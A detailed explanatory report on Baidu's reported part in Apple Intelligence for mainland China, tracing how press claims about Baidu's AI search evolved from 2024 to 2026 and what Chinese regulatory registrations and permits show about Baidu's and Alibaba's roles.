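# Baidu's role in Apple Intelligence search in China

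## Apple Intelligence, Baidu and search on iPhones in China

TechNode's *Baidu to power AI search for Apple's Apple Intelligence in China* (July 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese search company Baidu was building an AI-powered search feature for iPhones in China. The feature would be part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features for its devices. Baidu had confirmed the day before the report that it was working with Apple on AI features for the Chinese market. As of early December 2026, the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence is still in testing, and Apple plans to release it to the public this month with iOS 27.3, the next iPhone operating system update. In the test version, Baidu supplies the default image search in the camera feature, while Qwen, a family of AI models from the e-commerce company Alibaba, answers users' questions.

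In July, TechNode's sources described a search feature that handles both images and text, along with improvements to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for Chinese users. That is broader than image search alone, and it is unclear whether image search is all of Baidu's work for Apple or only the part that was ready by November. The word "search" adds to the uncertainty because it can mean several things on a phone, and Baidu already provided one of them on Chinese iPhones before Apple Intelligence arrived.

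### What Apple Intelligence does

Apple Intelligence is a set of features in the iPhone's existing apps and menus. It first reached users in the United States in 2024 with iOS 18.1, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27.3 Beta Brings Apple Intelligence to China* (2026). Writing Tools rewrites, proofreads or summarises selected text. Clean Up removes passers-by or stray objects from photos and fills in the background. Live Translation works in messages, phone calls and, through some AirPods, face-to-face conversations. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (ifeng), in *iOS 27.3测试版上线，国行iPhone可体验苹果智能* (2026), also lists summaries of emails, notifications and call transcripts, a way to search one's own photos by description, and Genmoji, which creates new emoji from written descriptions.

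On its support pages, Apple promises a "core set" of Apple Intelligence features for mainland China, and it is withholding the newer ones. The technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr), in *实测 iPhone 国行 AI* (2026), tried the test version on its release day and judged it to be essentially what Apple shipped abroad in 2024. Some of the older features are also missing or limited. ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, lists Apple's image-making app Image Playground and the newer version of Genmoji as absent, and the text generation tools as limited.

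The release is nevertheless close. Apple sent developers a third test version of iOS 27.3 on 1 December, according to 快科技's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026). Apple Intelligence in China will run on the iPhone 15 Pro and later models with at least the same generation of chip. iPads, Macs and the Vision Pro headset will follow once Apple has the approvals. According to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026), an iPhone bought in mainland China keeps the Chinese version abroad. Its suppliers therefore stay the same when the owner travels.

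Siri AI is a different product, despite the similar name. Apple announced it on 8 June 2026 at WWDC, its yearly developer conference, and Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) describes it as "an entirely new version of Siri". Its main selling points are that it can take into account what is on the screen, use the user's personal information and carry out a task across several apps. 爱范儿 gives an example of what users are waiting for: taking the restaurant address a friend has just sent, adding it to tonight's calendar and working out how long the trip from the office will take. The older Siri in the Chinese version cannot do that, but it accepts typed requests, keeps track of a conversation somewhat better than before and can pass difficult questions to Qwen.

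Neither the December release nor the July approval covers Siri AI. Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK'd to Launch in China* (2026) noted on the day the news came out that Chinese regulators had cleared the features Apple announced in 2024, and that it was unclear from the coverage whether Siri AI would follow. TechNode's sources, who spoke of Baidu "enhancing Siri", could therefore have meant the old Siri, which Chinese users are about to get, or the new one, for which nobody has given a Chinese release date. The amount of work for Baidu would be very different in each case.

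Most of what testers have seen of Baidu sits in Visual Intelligence, the feature that answers questions about, translates or searches for what the camera sees. The user holds down the camera button on the side of the phone and points it at something, and three buttons appear on the screen. DoNews, in *一文看清楚：iPhone 国行 AI主要有哪些功能*, explains them with everyday cases:

- **Ask** sends the picture and a question to Qwen. With the camera on an English menu, the user can ask which dishes suit someone who does not eat seafood, and Qwen replies from what is on the menu.
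- **Translate** turns foreign text in the picture, such as a road sign or a product label, into the user's language.
- **Search** looks for similar pictures, and Baidu's image search does this by default.

All three start from the same camera view, so a user could easily mistake them for one service, but two competing companies are behind the Ask and Search buttons. Baidu is also only the default. If the phone has an app with its own visual search, such as the shopping app Dewu, that app's results are available under the same button.

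### Three meanings of "search"

Ordinary web search, in which the user types words and gets a list of links, is the oldest of the three. Baidu has long provided it on Chinese iPhones. MacRumors' *Apple Struggling to Adapt Apple Intelligence for China* (2024) noted that Apple already used Baidu for default search results in Safari and Siri. That arrangement predates the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence and does not depend on it.

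It also makes later reports harder to interpret. *苹果AI国内采用双合作伙伴* (钛媒体, October 2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said that Apple would embed Baidu's software services in Siri and Visual Intelligence. The test version supports the claim about Visual Intelligence. The claim about Siri is hard to assess because fetching web results from Baidu would be enough to make it true, and Siri was already doing that two years earlier.

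Image search takes a picture as the query and returns similar pictures, or pages that contain them. A person who photographs a pair of shoes gets photographs of the same or similar shoes, perhaps with a link to a shop, and has to judge the matches themselves. This requires a model that can compare pictures and a large collection to compare them with, but not a system that writes sentences. Baidu has the collection because it runs a search engine. The photo search listed above is a separate feature that searches the owner's own library, using an index that the phone has to build first, and Baidu has no reported part in it.

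In AI search, a language model reads the results and writes an answer. Cheng's *Baidu integrates AI into search as rivals pursue superapp ambitions* describes two forms of it at Baidu. One, Baikan, puts a headline image and a written answer among the search results. The other is a chatbot, Ernie Bot, which users open with a button in the middle of Baidu's app. Either would fit TechNode's phrase "AI-powered search experience" better than a picture lookup does.

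Neither 爱范儿 nor DoNews describes anything like this from Baidu in the test version. The closest feature in Visual Intelligence, a written answer about what the camera shows, comes from Qwen. If Baidu was building AI search in the strict sense, either it has not reached the test version or Alibaba has taken the role meant for it. If TechNode's sources used "AI-powered" loosely, as people in the industry often do for anything with a neural network in it, the July report is broadly consistent with the November test version.

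### Baidu and Alibaba

Search is still the centre of Baidu's business. Baidu says its main app has more than 700 million monthly users. Its family of AI models is called Ernie. The latest version in Cheng's account, Ernie 5.0, came out on 22 January 2026 and handles text, images, audio and video in a single model. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told staff at the start of the year that the company's first priority was search agents (search tools built around a language model).

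Cheng's article describes how Baidu tries to win users for these models. Baidu puts Ernie inside the app people already have, while its competitors spend heavily to persuade people to download a new chatbot app. A default place in the iPhone's camera would extend Baidu's approach to another company's product. Cheng does not mention Apple, so this is an inference from the strategy, but it helps explain why Baidu might want even a modest place on the iPhone.

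Alibaba was an online shopping company before it moved into AI. Baptista, writing for Reuters, describes Qwen as a family of models that create text and images and analyse documents and photos. Qwen is also the name of Alibaba's chatbot app, which had more than 100 million monthly users by the end of 2025. To get the cloud answers on an iPhone, users sign in with a Qwen account or through Apple's own sign-in service. For errands such as shopping or sending a parcel, Siri can pass users to the Qwen app, which is connected to services including Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. Alibaba's place on the iPhone is probably worth more than Baidu's because it leads to an assistant that can sell things, while Baidu's slot in the camera leads to pictures on Baidu.

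In July statements relayed by Daring Fireball, Alibaba also described its role more specifically than Baidu did. Alibaba told the South China Morning Post, which it owns, that Qwen would be integrated into Apple Intelligence on iPhones, iPads, Macs and the Vision Pro, for uses including text and image generation. Baidu told the same newspaper that it was working with Apple to develop AI features.

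### On the phone and on servers

An AI feature can run on the phone or on a server. With on-device computing, the phone's own chip runs the model, so a photo or message never has to leave the phone. But the model has to fit into the phone's memory, and small models hold less knowledge and produce worse text than large ones. Server computing sends the request to a much larger model in a data centre, and the user has to trust whoever runs that data centre. Apple uses the phone where it can, for instance to summarise emails and notifications. It sends harder jobs outside China to Private Cloud Compute, its own system of servers. Apple has extended that system to NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres for its strongest model, under the same privacy guarantees.

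The Chinese version also divides work between the phone and servers, but different companies handle the server side. Clean Up, simple rewriting and Live Translation run on the phone, though 爱范儿 had to download about two gigabytes for each language before translation would work. Siri could not produce a four-day travel plan on its own, so it asked for permission to call Qwen and ended the request when the user refused. According to MacDailyNews, such requests go to servers in China rather than to Private Cloud Compute. Image searches must also leave the phone because they search Baidu's collection of pictures. Baidu's known role in the Chinese version is therefore on the server side, and most everyday features do not involve the company.

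Apple's own models run on the phone, but even these may be specific to China. The Standard's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* cites unnamed people who said that Apple had trained a separate model for the country with Alibaba. Neither company responded to requests for comment, so the claim rests on these sources alone. If they are right, Alibaba is involved in both halves of the system, and Baidu's share looks even smaller.

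### Who does these jobs elsewhere

Outside China, American companies provide these features. OpenAI's ChatGPT handles questions that Siri can't, helps write new text and answers questions about pictures, while Google provides image search. In China, Qwen replaces ChatGPT in all three roles. In March 2026, Apple accidentally switched on Apple Intelligence for some users in China for a short time. City News Service's *Apple says Chinese mainland iPhone AI rollout not official* reports that Bloomberg's Mark Gurman thought the release was a mistake partly because the system appeared to rely on Google's reverse image search, although China blocks Google's services. Apple needed another company to provide an image search that Chinese users could reach, and Baidu was the obvious candidate.

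Apple needed local partners for the language models too, because Chinese law, as 9to5Mac summarises it, permits only Chinese AI models.

Besides search, Google supplies the Gemini models behind Siri AI in most countries, but nobody has shown Baidu's Ernie doing comparable work in the Chinese version. The financial terms may also differ. In December 2024, MacRumors reported that Apple was paying Baidu a fee for its models and covering the computing costs, whereas Apple's agreement with OpenAI reportedly cost neither side anything. But at that time Baidu was expected to supply the models. By February 2025, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China*, Alibaba was reportedly building the main system and Baidu was contributing on a smaller scale. The terms reported for the larger role are therefore a poor guide to what Apple pays Baidu, if anything, for an image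 search.

iPhones sold in mainland China download a security mechanism from a local company that checks the content of Apple's AI features. These arrangements have no counterpart to it abroad. The company's identity is uncertain. In mid-2025, BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* relayed a report that Alibaba would filter the output to meet government requirements and that Baidu would handle Visual Intelligence and search. A year later, TechNode described code in a test version of iOS 27 that mentions the mechanism without naming its supplier. No report here connects Baidu to content checking.

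The table lists the company reported to handle each job. TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026) confirms that Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence use Qwen.

| Job | Company reported in the Chinese version | Company outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Text features (rewriting, summaries) | Apple, with a model trained with Alibaba's support according to The Standard; Alibaba's Qwen for writing new text | Apple; OpenAI for writing new text |
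| Open-ended questions, spoken, typed or about a picture | Alibaba (Qwen) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) |
| Image search | Baidu, as the default | Google |
| Content checking | A local company, unnamed in the code; Alibaba according to BGR in 2025 | No counterpart reported |

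## Press reports and company statements about Baidu's part

Journalists have linked Baidu to Apple's AI plans since March 2024, three months before Apple announced Apple Intelligence. Since then, Baidu's reported role has shrunk from supplying the main AI models to supplying a search feature. Most of the reporting relies on unnamed sources, and many articles summarise other articles, so there is much less evidence than the number of headlines suggests.

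### From main partner to second partner

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2024 that Apple had held talks with Baidu about supplying AI for iPhones in China. The Verge's *Apple’s plans for AI in China could involve Baidu* called this unsurprising because China has strict rules on what chatbots produce, what data companies train them on and how they store users' data. Samsung had already put Baidu's chatbot Ernie on the Galaxy S24 in China earlier that year. Apple and Baidu had "yet to reach" a partnership on generative AI, according to the headline of a MacRumors item of 26 March, *iOS 18 Rumor* (2024).

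By December 2024, engineers from both companies were working on the project, Qianer Liu and Wayne Ma reported in *Apple Hits Snags Adapting Baidu's AI Models for China Users* for The Information, an American subscription technology news site. Two people familiar with the situation told them that Apple and Baidu were preparing AI features for iPhones sold in China in 2025. A person with direct knowledge of the project said that Baidu's models struggled to understand prompts and to respond accurately in situations common for iPhone users.

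MacRumors, summarising the article, named the model as Ernie 4.0, then Baidu's most advanced. The engineers were adapting it to work on both servers and the phone. Baidu was therefore set to do the server work that Alibaba now does and at least some of the on-device work that Apple now does with its own models.

The companies also disagreed about how the model should answer requests. Baidu wanted the answers to follow from the model's training data, while Apple wanted them to take account of how each person used the phone. Baidu also wanted to save and analyse iPhone users' data, which Apple's privacy commitments forbid. Baidu's model was failing on iPhone users' requests, and a record of them would have been the best material for fixing it. But Apple could not have agreed without giving Chinese customers weaker privacy than it promises everyone else. MacRumors did not report a settlement.

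The Information reported on 11 February 2025 that Apple had turned to Alibaba. Other outlets' summaries of that report differ on how far the move had progressed. Fortune's *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up* (Lim, 2025) says Apple was considering Baidu's competitors, particularly Alibaba. TMTPost's *Baidu Still Works with Apple to Develop AI Features on iPhone* says Apple and Alibaba had already submitted jointly developed features to regulators. Both summaries attribute the change to the poor performance of Baidu's models.

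TMTPost also reported that Apple looked at models from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek, and passed over DeepSeek because the start-up lacked the staff and experience to serve so large a customer. Alibaba's advantage was its shopping business, which gave it more personal data on Chinese consumers than its rivals had. Apple's choice of Alibaba fits the earlier disagreement, in which Apple wanted personalised answers.

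On 13 February, two days after its article on Alibaba, The Information reported that Baidu was still an Apple partner and was developing an AI search feature for images and text, along with upgrades to the Chinese version of Siri. The Information interpreted the two partnerships as a hedge by Apple, which was signing non-exclusive agreements with more than one Chinese company.

This is the earliest appearance of the search claim that resurfaced in July 2026. In mid-2025, BGR relayed a report that Baidu would also handle Visual Intelligence, but that claim turned out to be too broad.

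### The reports of 15 and 16 July 2026

The claim that Baidu was involved resurfaced on the day the CAC, China's internet regulator, announced that it had registered Apple Intelligence. That evening, *百度为苹果智能提供AI搜索功能* (2026), from the investor news outlet STAR Market Daily, which covers technology companies, cited people familiar with the matter who said that Apple and Baidu would work together on AI features for Chinese iPhone users. They said Baidu was concentrating on AI-based search. The article also reported that a blogger, independently of these sources, had found the words "Baidu Visual Search" in the code of an iOS 27 test version in June.

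National Business Daily published almost the same statement 78 minutes after the STAR Market Daily report appeared on 凤凰网. Its reporter had learned of the cooperation that day, also from people familiar with the matter. Neither newspaper said how many sources it had or whether they worked for Apple, Baidu or someone else.

Other outlets then repeated the claim. Shortly before 11 p.m., 钛媒体's *消息称百度为苹果 Apple 智能提供 AI 搜索功能* (2026) covered the search function, the code and the registration in one brief, but wrote "reports say" instead of citing people familiar with the matter. TechNode followed on 16 July with the English summary that most readers outside China would have seen. It attributed the cooperation to "sources" and added that Qwen would provide the underlying AI capabilities. It expected the features in the autumn with the official iOS release, but Apple has since scheduled them for December.

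By 16 July, at least four publications had carried the story. Only STAR Market Daily and National Business Daily had clearly claimed to have spoken to anyone themselves. TechNode marked its item as its own reporting, but the part about Baidu contains only what the two Chinese newspapers had published the day before.

### The wording of February 2025 and July 2026

The July statement closely resembles TMTPost's paraphrase of The Information's report from 17 months earlier. The table shows them side by side, with the two Chinese versions translated literally.

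| Element | TMTPost, February 2025 | STAR Market Daily, July 2026 | National Business Daily, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | "an AI-powered search feature" | an AI-based search function | an AI-based search function |
| What it handles | "images and text" | images and text | images and text |
| Where it belongs | "these features are part of a suite of functions known as Apple Intelligence" | as part of the "Apple Intelligence" feature suite | these features are part of a feature suite called "Apple Intelligence" |
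| Siri | "upgrades to the Chinese version of Siri voice assistant" | and upgrades into the Chinese version of the Siri voice assistant | and upgrades into the Chinese version of the Siri voice assistant |

The four matching elements don't by themselves show that the Chinese reports were translated from the English one, since a source describing the same project twice might well mention the same four things. The grammar is stronger evidence. In the English version, "upgrades" is a noun, and Baidu is working on a search feature and improvements to Siri. Both Chinese newspapers use a verb, 升级为 ("to upgrade into"), so they literally report that Baidu's search function will turn into the Chinese Siri. That is a strange description of a product, but it is what a translator would write after mistaking the English noun for a verb.

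Both reports use the same odd phrase about Siri, so the reporters more likely worked from a written text based on an English original than from separate conversations about the project. National Business Daily probably did not just rework the STAR Market Daily report, because its phrase about "these features" is closer to the 2025 English wording than anything in STAR Market Daily's shorter version.

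None of this shows who wrote the text or how it reached the newspapers. A source may have sent both a prepared statement that drew on the old report, or each reporter may have obtained a brief confirmation and taken the details from a Chinese translation of The Information's article. The comparison also relies on TMTPost's paraphrase, which may differ from The Information's own sentence.

A more innocent explanation is that Baidu's job had not changed. Apple had repeatedly delayed the Chinese release. 鲍's *苹果中国版AI定档12月上线* lists the successive targets as May 2025, the end of 2025 and spring 2026. If Baidu was still working on the same unreleased feature, a description from February 2025 could still have been correct in July 2026. This would explain the matching facts, but it is unlikely to explain the matching grammar.

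The July reports are therefore probably weaker evidence of what Baidu was building than two independent confirmations would be. They are some evidence that people with knowledge of the project still stood by the description that summer. But the details beyond image search, the handling of text and the work on Siri, may date from early 2025. The newspapers may have described an old plan, parts of which Apple had already dropped or given to Alibaba. This is another possible explanation for why Baidu has turned up only as the default image search in the November test version.

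TechNode's English readers could not have noticed any of this. The clumsy phrase about Siri became "enhancing Siri with capabilities tailored for the Chinese market", which reads like new and fairly specific information.

### The October 2026 reports

Bloomberg reported on 14 October that Apple would release the Chinese version in December with iOS 27.3 and without Siri AI. 凤凰网's *终于来了 消息称中国苹果AI功能将于12月上线* (2026) relayed the report in Chinese, including its statement that Apple was also working with Baidu on search and Siri-related features. In 鲍's version of the same passage, the work was on localising those features, which sounds more like adapting something that already exists.

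凤凰网's version attributes the release plan to people familiar with the matter. The sentence about Baidu comes later, directly after one that begins "according to earlier reports" and concerns the security mechanism Apple developed with Alibaba, so it may be background from older coverage. Apple confirmed the date, the iOS version and the absence of Siri AI two weeks later, which shows that Bloomberg's sources knew the schedule. That confirmation does not support the Baidu claim if that claim came from another source.

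Shortly after noon on 15 October, Beijing time, 钛媒体 published the claim that Apple would embed Baidu's software services in Siri and Visual Intelligence. Its headline made the much stronger claim that Baidu would be in charge of both. Baidu's software would count as embedded in Visual Intelligence even if Baidu supplied only a single button and Alibaba provided most of the feature. The brief opens with "according to media reports", so the people familiar with the matter whom it cites may be Bloomberg's sources.

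The finance portal Eastmoney carried the same item half an hour later and credited it to Cailianshe, a financial news agency. Cailianshe's account had also posted the STAR Market Daily report on 凤凰网 in July. Because the July and October claims reached the public partly through the same agency, the October claim should not be treated as a separate confirmation of the July one. 钛媒体 cited the "Baidu Visual Search" code as verification, but that name refers to visual search and supports only the Visual Intelligence half of the claim.

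The most precise account appeared on 31 October, four days before developers could try the test version. 爱范儿's *刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026) listed Baidu as a partner, mainly for image search in Visual Intelligence, and said Qwen handled understanding and generating text. 爱范儿 gave no source for Baidu's role, though it credited "relevant channels" for the detail that Apple uses several Qwen models rather than one fixed version. Its description of Baidu's role matches what testers found the following week. That role is much narrower than the one in the July reports and does not include work on Siri.

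### Statements by Alibaba and Baidu

Alibaba spoke publicly about working with Apple on these features before Baidu did. Alibaba's chairman, Joseph Tsai, told the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 13 February 2025 that Apple had talked to a number of Chinese companies. "They want to use our AI to power their phones," Tsai said, according to TMTPost. The Information reported the same day that Baidu was still a partner.

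Baidu's Robin Li had spoken at the same summit two days earlier. The remarks Lim quotes are about the falling cost of running AI models and the need to keep investing. Baidu did not immediately answer Fortune's request for comment.

Baidu confirmed on 15 July 2026 that it was working with Apple on AI features, in the same South China Morning Post article that carried Alibaba's more specific statement. In the passage that Daring Fireball reproduces, the newspaper quotes Alibaba directly but only paraphrases Baidu, and it calls both companies "technical partners". Daring Fireball's headline went further than Baidu's statement, saying that Apple was using AI models from both companies.

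ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu* noted that the companies had not revealed how they would divide the work.

The statement also matches only part of what STAR Market Daily and National Business Daily published that day. Both newspapers began by reporting that Apple and Baidu would develop AI features for Chinese iPhone users, which is roughly what Baidu confirmed. The only sources for the search function and the Siri upgrade, which the newspapers mentioned next, were still unnamed.

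### Apple's announcement of 30 October

Apple said little about its Chinese partners for most of 2026. After accidentally switching on Apple Intelligence for some users in March, it told City News Service that it had not formally launched the service in mainland China and that a launch would depend on regulatory approval. On 15 October, a spokesperson declined to comment on the Bloomberg report. Tim Cook, now Apple's executive chairman, was giving interviews in Shanghai that day.

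Cook confirmed to the news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) that Apple Intelligence had received approval in China (*苹果智能11月4日起对国行iOS用户开放测试，12月正式推出*, 2026). According to the article, he also listed translation, writing tools and the removal of objects from photos among the first features, and ruled out Siri AI. His reported remarks cover features and timing but do not mention suppliers.

Apple published its announcement on its Chinese newsroom site on 30 October, American time (the morning of 31 October in Beijing). It said it had reached an agreement with Alibaba to support Qwen in some Apple Intelligence features, and named Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence. 3DM's *国行Apple智能官宣落地 接入阿里千问11月4日开启测试* (2026) reproduces the text almost in full, including a list of fifteen features. Baidu's name does not appear in it.

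The entry on Visual Intelligence, the feature that contains Baidu's image search, is a single sentence that says users can learn about the objects and places around them through the iPhone's camera. 3DM's copy includes a footnote number after the sentence but omits the footnote, which could mention Baidu.

In *牵手阿里千问，苹果智能即将登陆中国市场*, 王 (2026) wrote for National Business Daily that Apple had officially confirmed its cooperation with Alibaba. The article did not mention Baidu, although the same newspaper had reported from its own sources three and a half months earlier that Baidu would take part. 凤凰网's *苹果智能将登陆中国* (2026) also mentioned only Alibaba.

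Apple has not said why it presented the two companies so differently, but it may have had practical reasons. Qwen appears under its own name in the menus, and users have to sign in before they can use it, so Apple had to explain what it was. Baidu's image search needs less introduction, and Apple may regard it as an extension of the web search Baidu already provides on Chinese iPhones rather than as an AI partnership. Apple may also have wanted to avoid drawing attention to a supplier whose models it had reportedly rejected.

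China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) reported Apple's promise to ask users for permission before sending a question, document or image to Qwen. Alibaba added that it would not use the requests or responses to train its models. It thus publicly accepted the kind of limit that Baidu had reportedly resisted in 2024, when Baidu wanted to keep and analyse iPhone users' data.

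Alibaba's promise covers Qwen but not the photos that people send to Baidu with the Search button next to it. Photos can be as revealing as written questions, and a search company could use them to improve its image search, much as Baidu once hoped to use iPhone requests to improve Ernie. Apple may have privately obtained the same commitment from Baidu, or it may treat an image search like any other web search, under the search company's own terms.

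### What Baidu's confirmation covers

Baidu's statement of 15 July confirmed that its partnership with Apple had survived Apple's choice of Alibaba. This had been uncertain because Apple had reportedly found Baidu's models inadequate and fallen out with the company over data, and Alibaba's chairman had spoken as if Apple had chosen only one company. Baidu also linked its work to Apple Intelligence itself, not just to the older arrangement for web results in Safari and Siri.

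The phrase "AI features" does not identify the product. It could mean the image search that testers later found, a search that writes answers, or something that has not appeared yet. The plural may suggest more than one feature, but company representatives use such phrases loosely, so it is weak evidence. 爱范儿's account and the test version both point to image search. For anything beyond that, the evidence still comes from the unnamed sources of 2025 and 2026.

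Baidu did not disclose the terms, and the fee reported in 2024 was for its language models. The Information described the 2025 agreements as non-exclusive. If that still holds, Apple could replace Baidu as the default or add a competitor alongside it, and Baidu could offer the same search to other phone makers.

The claim about Siri has the weakest support. It appears in The Information's February 2025 report, in the July reports that resemble it, and in the October coverage, which may have drawn on both. Apple names Qwen as the outside model that Siri can call on, and Baidu's statement, as the South China Morning Post relayed it, does not mention Siri. TechNode published the July wording a month after Apple announced Siri AI, but if that wording dates from February 2025, it is 16 months older than the announcement and is not evidence that Baidu is working on the new assistant.

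## Government records in China and the United States

Two Chinese authorities had to clear Apple Intelligence before Apple could release it. The CAC registered the service in July 2026, and the industry ministry, MIIT, issued network access permits in late September. A registration identifies the company responsible for a service but not necessarily its suppliers, so Baidu could be involved in the Chinese version without being named in the registration. Baidu does appear in American records, because the Pentagon put it and Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, though Apple may still work with them.

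### Who has to register

China regulates services that generate text or images under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. The rules apply to "providers". The law firm Han Kun (2023) noted that month that a company counts as a provider even if it only offers generative AI through a programming interface (API), which lets one company's software call another's. On a Chinese iPhone, that would make Alibaba a provider for Qwen's answers, while Apple is the provider of the model that runs on the phone.

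Providers have to register with the CAC if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A Guangzhou government guide to AI filings describes the procedure. The provincial office of the CAC receives the application and sends it up to the national office. The company must assess the safety of its service and also file the underlying algorithm, which takes four documents:

- a signed commitment
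- an account of how the company organises responsibility for algorithm safety
- the company's own assessment of the algorithm's safety
- the information that the CAC will publish

A company that only calls a model someone else has registered can use a lighter procedure, known as *dengji*. Both procedures are routine. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), 48 services completed the full registration in January and February 2026, and 46 applications or functions completed the lighter one.

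Ordinary search comes under older rules on recommendation algorithms, which also cover retrieving and filtering existing material. A company has ten working days after launch to file such an algorithm, so it does not need advance clearance. These rules probably apply to Baidu's image search.

AI search would need a registered model, and Baidu already has one. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) mentions Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, among the services registered by the end of March 2025. Apple could presumably have used Ernie through the lighter procedure.

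### What the safety tests require

The safety assessment includes tests of what the model writes. Since November 2025, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 has set the requirements. It replaced a technical document of February 2024, TC260-003, which required three sets of test questions:

| Questions | Minimum number | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| General questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy | 2,000 | At least 90% of the sampled answers are acceptable |
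| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | The model refuses at least 95% of a sample |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | The model refuses no more than 5% of a sample |

The limit on refusals prevents a company from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so it has to give acceptable answers on subjects a cautious developer would prefer to avoid. Apple registered under the newer standard, whose thresholds may differ from these.

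The tests are better suited to chatbots than to much of Apple Intelligence. A writing tool mostly works on text the user has already written, and a summary of a message about a banned subject is hard to classify as an answer or a refusal. This may be one reason Apple's Chinese software includes a security mechanism from a local company.

### The registration of July 2026

The CAC registered Apple Intelligence on 8 July 2026 and announced the registration a week later. 第一财经's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026) carried the announcement at 16:04 on 15 July, crediting the CAC's website. 张 (2026), in *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, reproduced the same text and its accompanying table for the state broadcaster CCTV.

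The text is a single sentence. In it, the CAC announces that it has registered seven generative AI services that run on phones, and Apple's is the only one it names outside the table. National Business Daily reported four details about Apple's entry:

- **Provider:** Apple Technology Development (Shanghai) Co., Ltd.
- **Service:** "Apple 智能", the Chinese name of Apple Intelligence
- **Date of registration:** 8 July 2026
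- **Intended use:** Apple phones

The other six services belong to Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) lists ZTE, Nubia's parent company, instead of Nubia. Neither Baidu nor Alibaba is among the seven providers, and the CAC's sentence does not mention either company.

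Samsung's entry helps to explain Baidu's absence from Apple's. On the day of the announcement, the Chinese developer ModelBest said that several of Samsung's flagship phones would use its models, Cheng reported in *ModelBest's on-device AI model is coming to Samsung smartphones*, but the registered provider is Samsung. If the CAC lists the phone maker even when another company supplies a model, Baidu's absence is weak evidence against a larger role. It also doesn't support the reports that Baidu was building an AI search feature. National Business Daily covered Apple's entry and those reports under one headline, so a reader could easily have thought that the CAC had approved Baidu's part.

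The claim that Apple would use Baidu's AI models also came from outside the government records. In The Standard's *Apple Intelligence AI service registered with China's cyberspace regulator*, an unnamed source said that Apple Intelligence would incorporate capabilities from both Baidu's and Alibaba's models, a description broad enough to include an image search.

The CAC's registration covers only iPhones, whereas Alibaba's statement of the same day also covered iPads, Macs and the Vision Pro. Apple is releasing the Chinese version on the iPhone first.

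The register also qualifies the common claim that China permits only Chinese AI models. Apple's Shanghai company is a Chinese legal entity, but Apple owns it and the service carries Apple's name. Alibaba's reported help with training may have made Apple's model more acceptable to the regulator. *Apple Intelligence to Launch in China* (Tsai, 2026) quotes William Gallagher's more modest claim that the approval process is so complex that American companies typically need a local partner.

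### Whether the registration covers Siri AI

Apple said in June that Siri AI would not be available in China while it worked through the regulatory requirements. Reporters disagreed in July about whether that problem had been resolved. Tolomia (2026), in *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout*, wrote that the CAC's approval had resolved it.

Daring Fireball's narrower reading has held up better, since Apple left Siri AI out of the December release. The registration alone does not show which reading is correct, because "Apple 智能" is the name of the whole set of features and the published details do not list its functions. But the CAC announced Apple 智能 as a service that runs on phones, while Siri AI also depends on Google's large models on servers, which Apple would have to replace in China.

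The timing also suggests that the registration doesn't cover Siri AI. Apple and Alibaba had reportedly submitted features to regulators by February 2025, 16 months before Apple announced Siri AI. The CAC registered the service only a month after that announcement, which would have left very little time to test a new assistant. Providers have to file changes to a registered algorithm, so Apple will probably have to file with the CAC again before it can offer Siri AI in China.

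### The network access permits

Techlicious' *China Clears Apple Intelligence for Launch on iPhones* called the CAC's registration the last major hurdle, but Apple still needed approval from MIIT. The CAC's registration covered the AI service and what it might write. MIIT approves the phone itself, which needs a network access permit before a company can sell it for use on Chinese networks. MIIT had cleared the phones without the outside AI models that Apple was adding to their system software.

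MIIT issued the permits in late September 2026, about eleven weeks after the CAC's registration. They covered Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang, Alibaba's family of models for generating images and video.

The permit for Tongyi Wanxiang is a little surprising because the December release lacks Image Playground, although Alibaba had said it would supply image generation. Apple may want to add image features later, or Qwen may call the image model when a user asks for a picture.

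Both of these models belong to Alibaba. Assuming Apple needed MIIT's approval for every outside generative model in the phone's software, Ernie should also have appeared in the permits if it was doing comparable work. On that assumption, the permits are better evidence than the CAC's registration that Baidu is not supplying a language model for the December release. They are compatible with Baidu supplying an image search, which does not generate content.

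### The applications that stalled in 2025

The CAC's registration came seventeen months after the first reports that Apple and Alibaba had applied. In June 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the applications were stuck at the CAC because of the US-China trade dispute. President Trump had sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods that spring. An AI service from one of America's largest companies, with a Chinese partner that wanted the business, would have been convenient for Beijing to hold back.

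The CAC did not publicly give a reason for the delay, so the link to trade depends on the newspaper's sources. Caixin reported that the July announcement was the first time the CAC had cleared AI models made specifically for smartphones, and that it cleared Chinese phone makers on the same day as Apple. Another possible explanation, then, is that the regulator needed time to decide how to test a model that runs on the phone, where a company can't correct a bad answer on its own servers.

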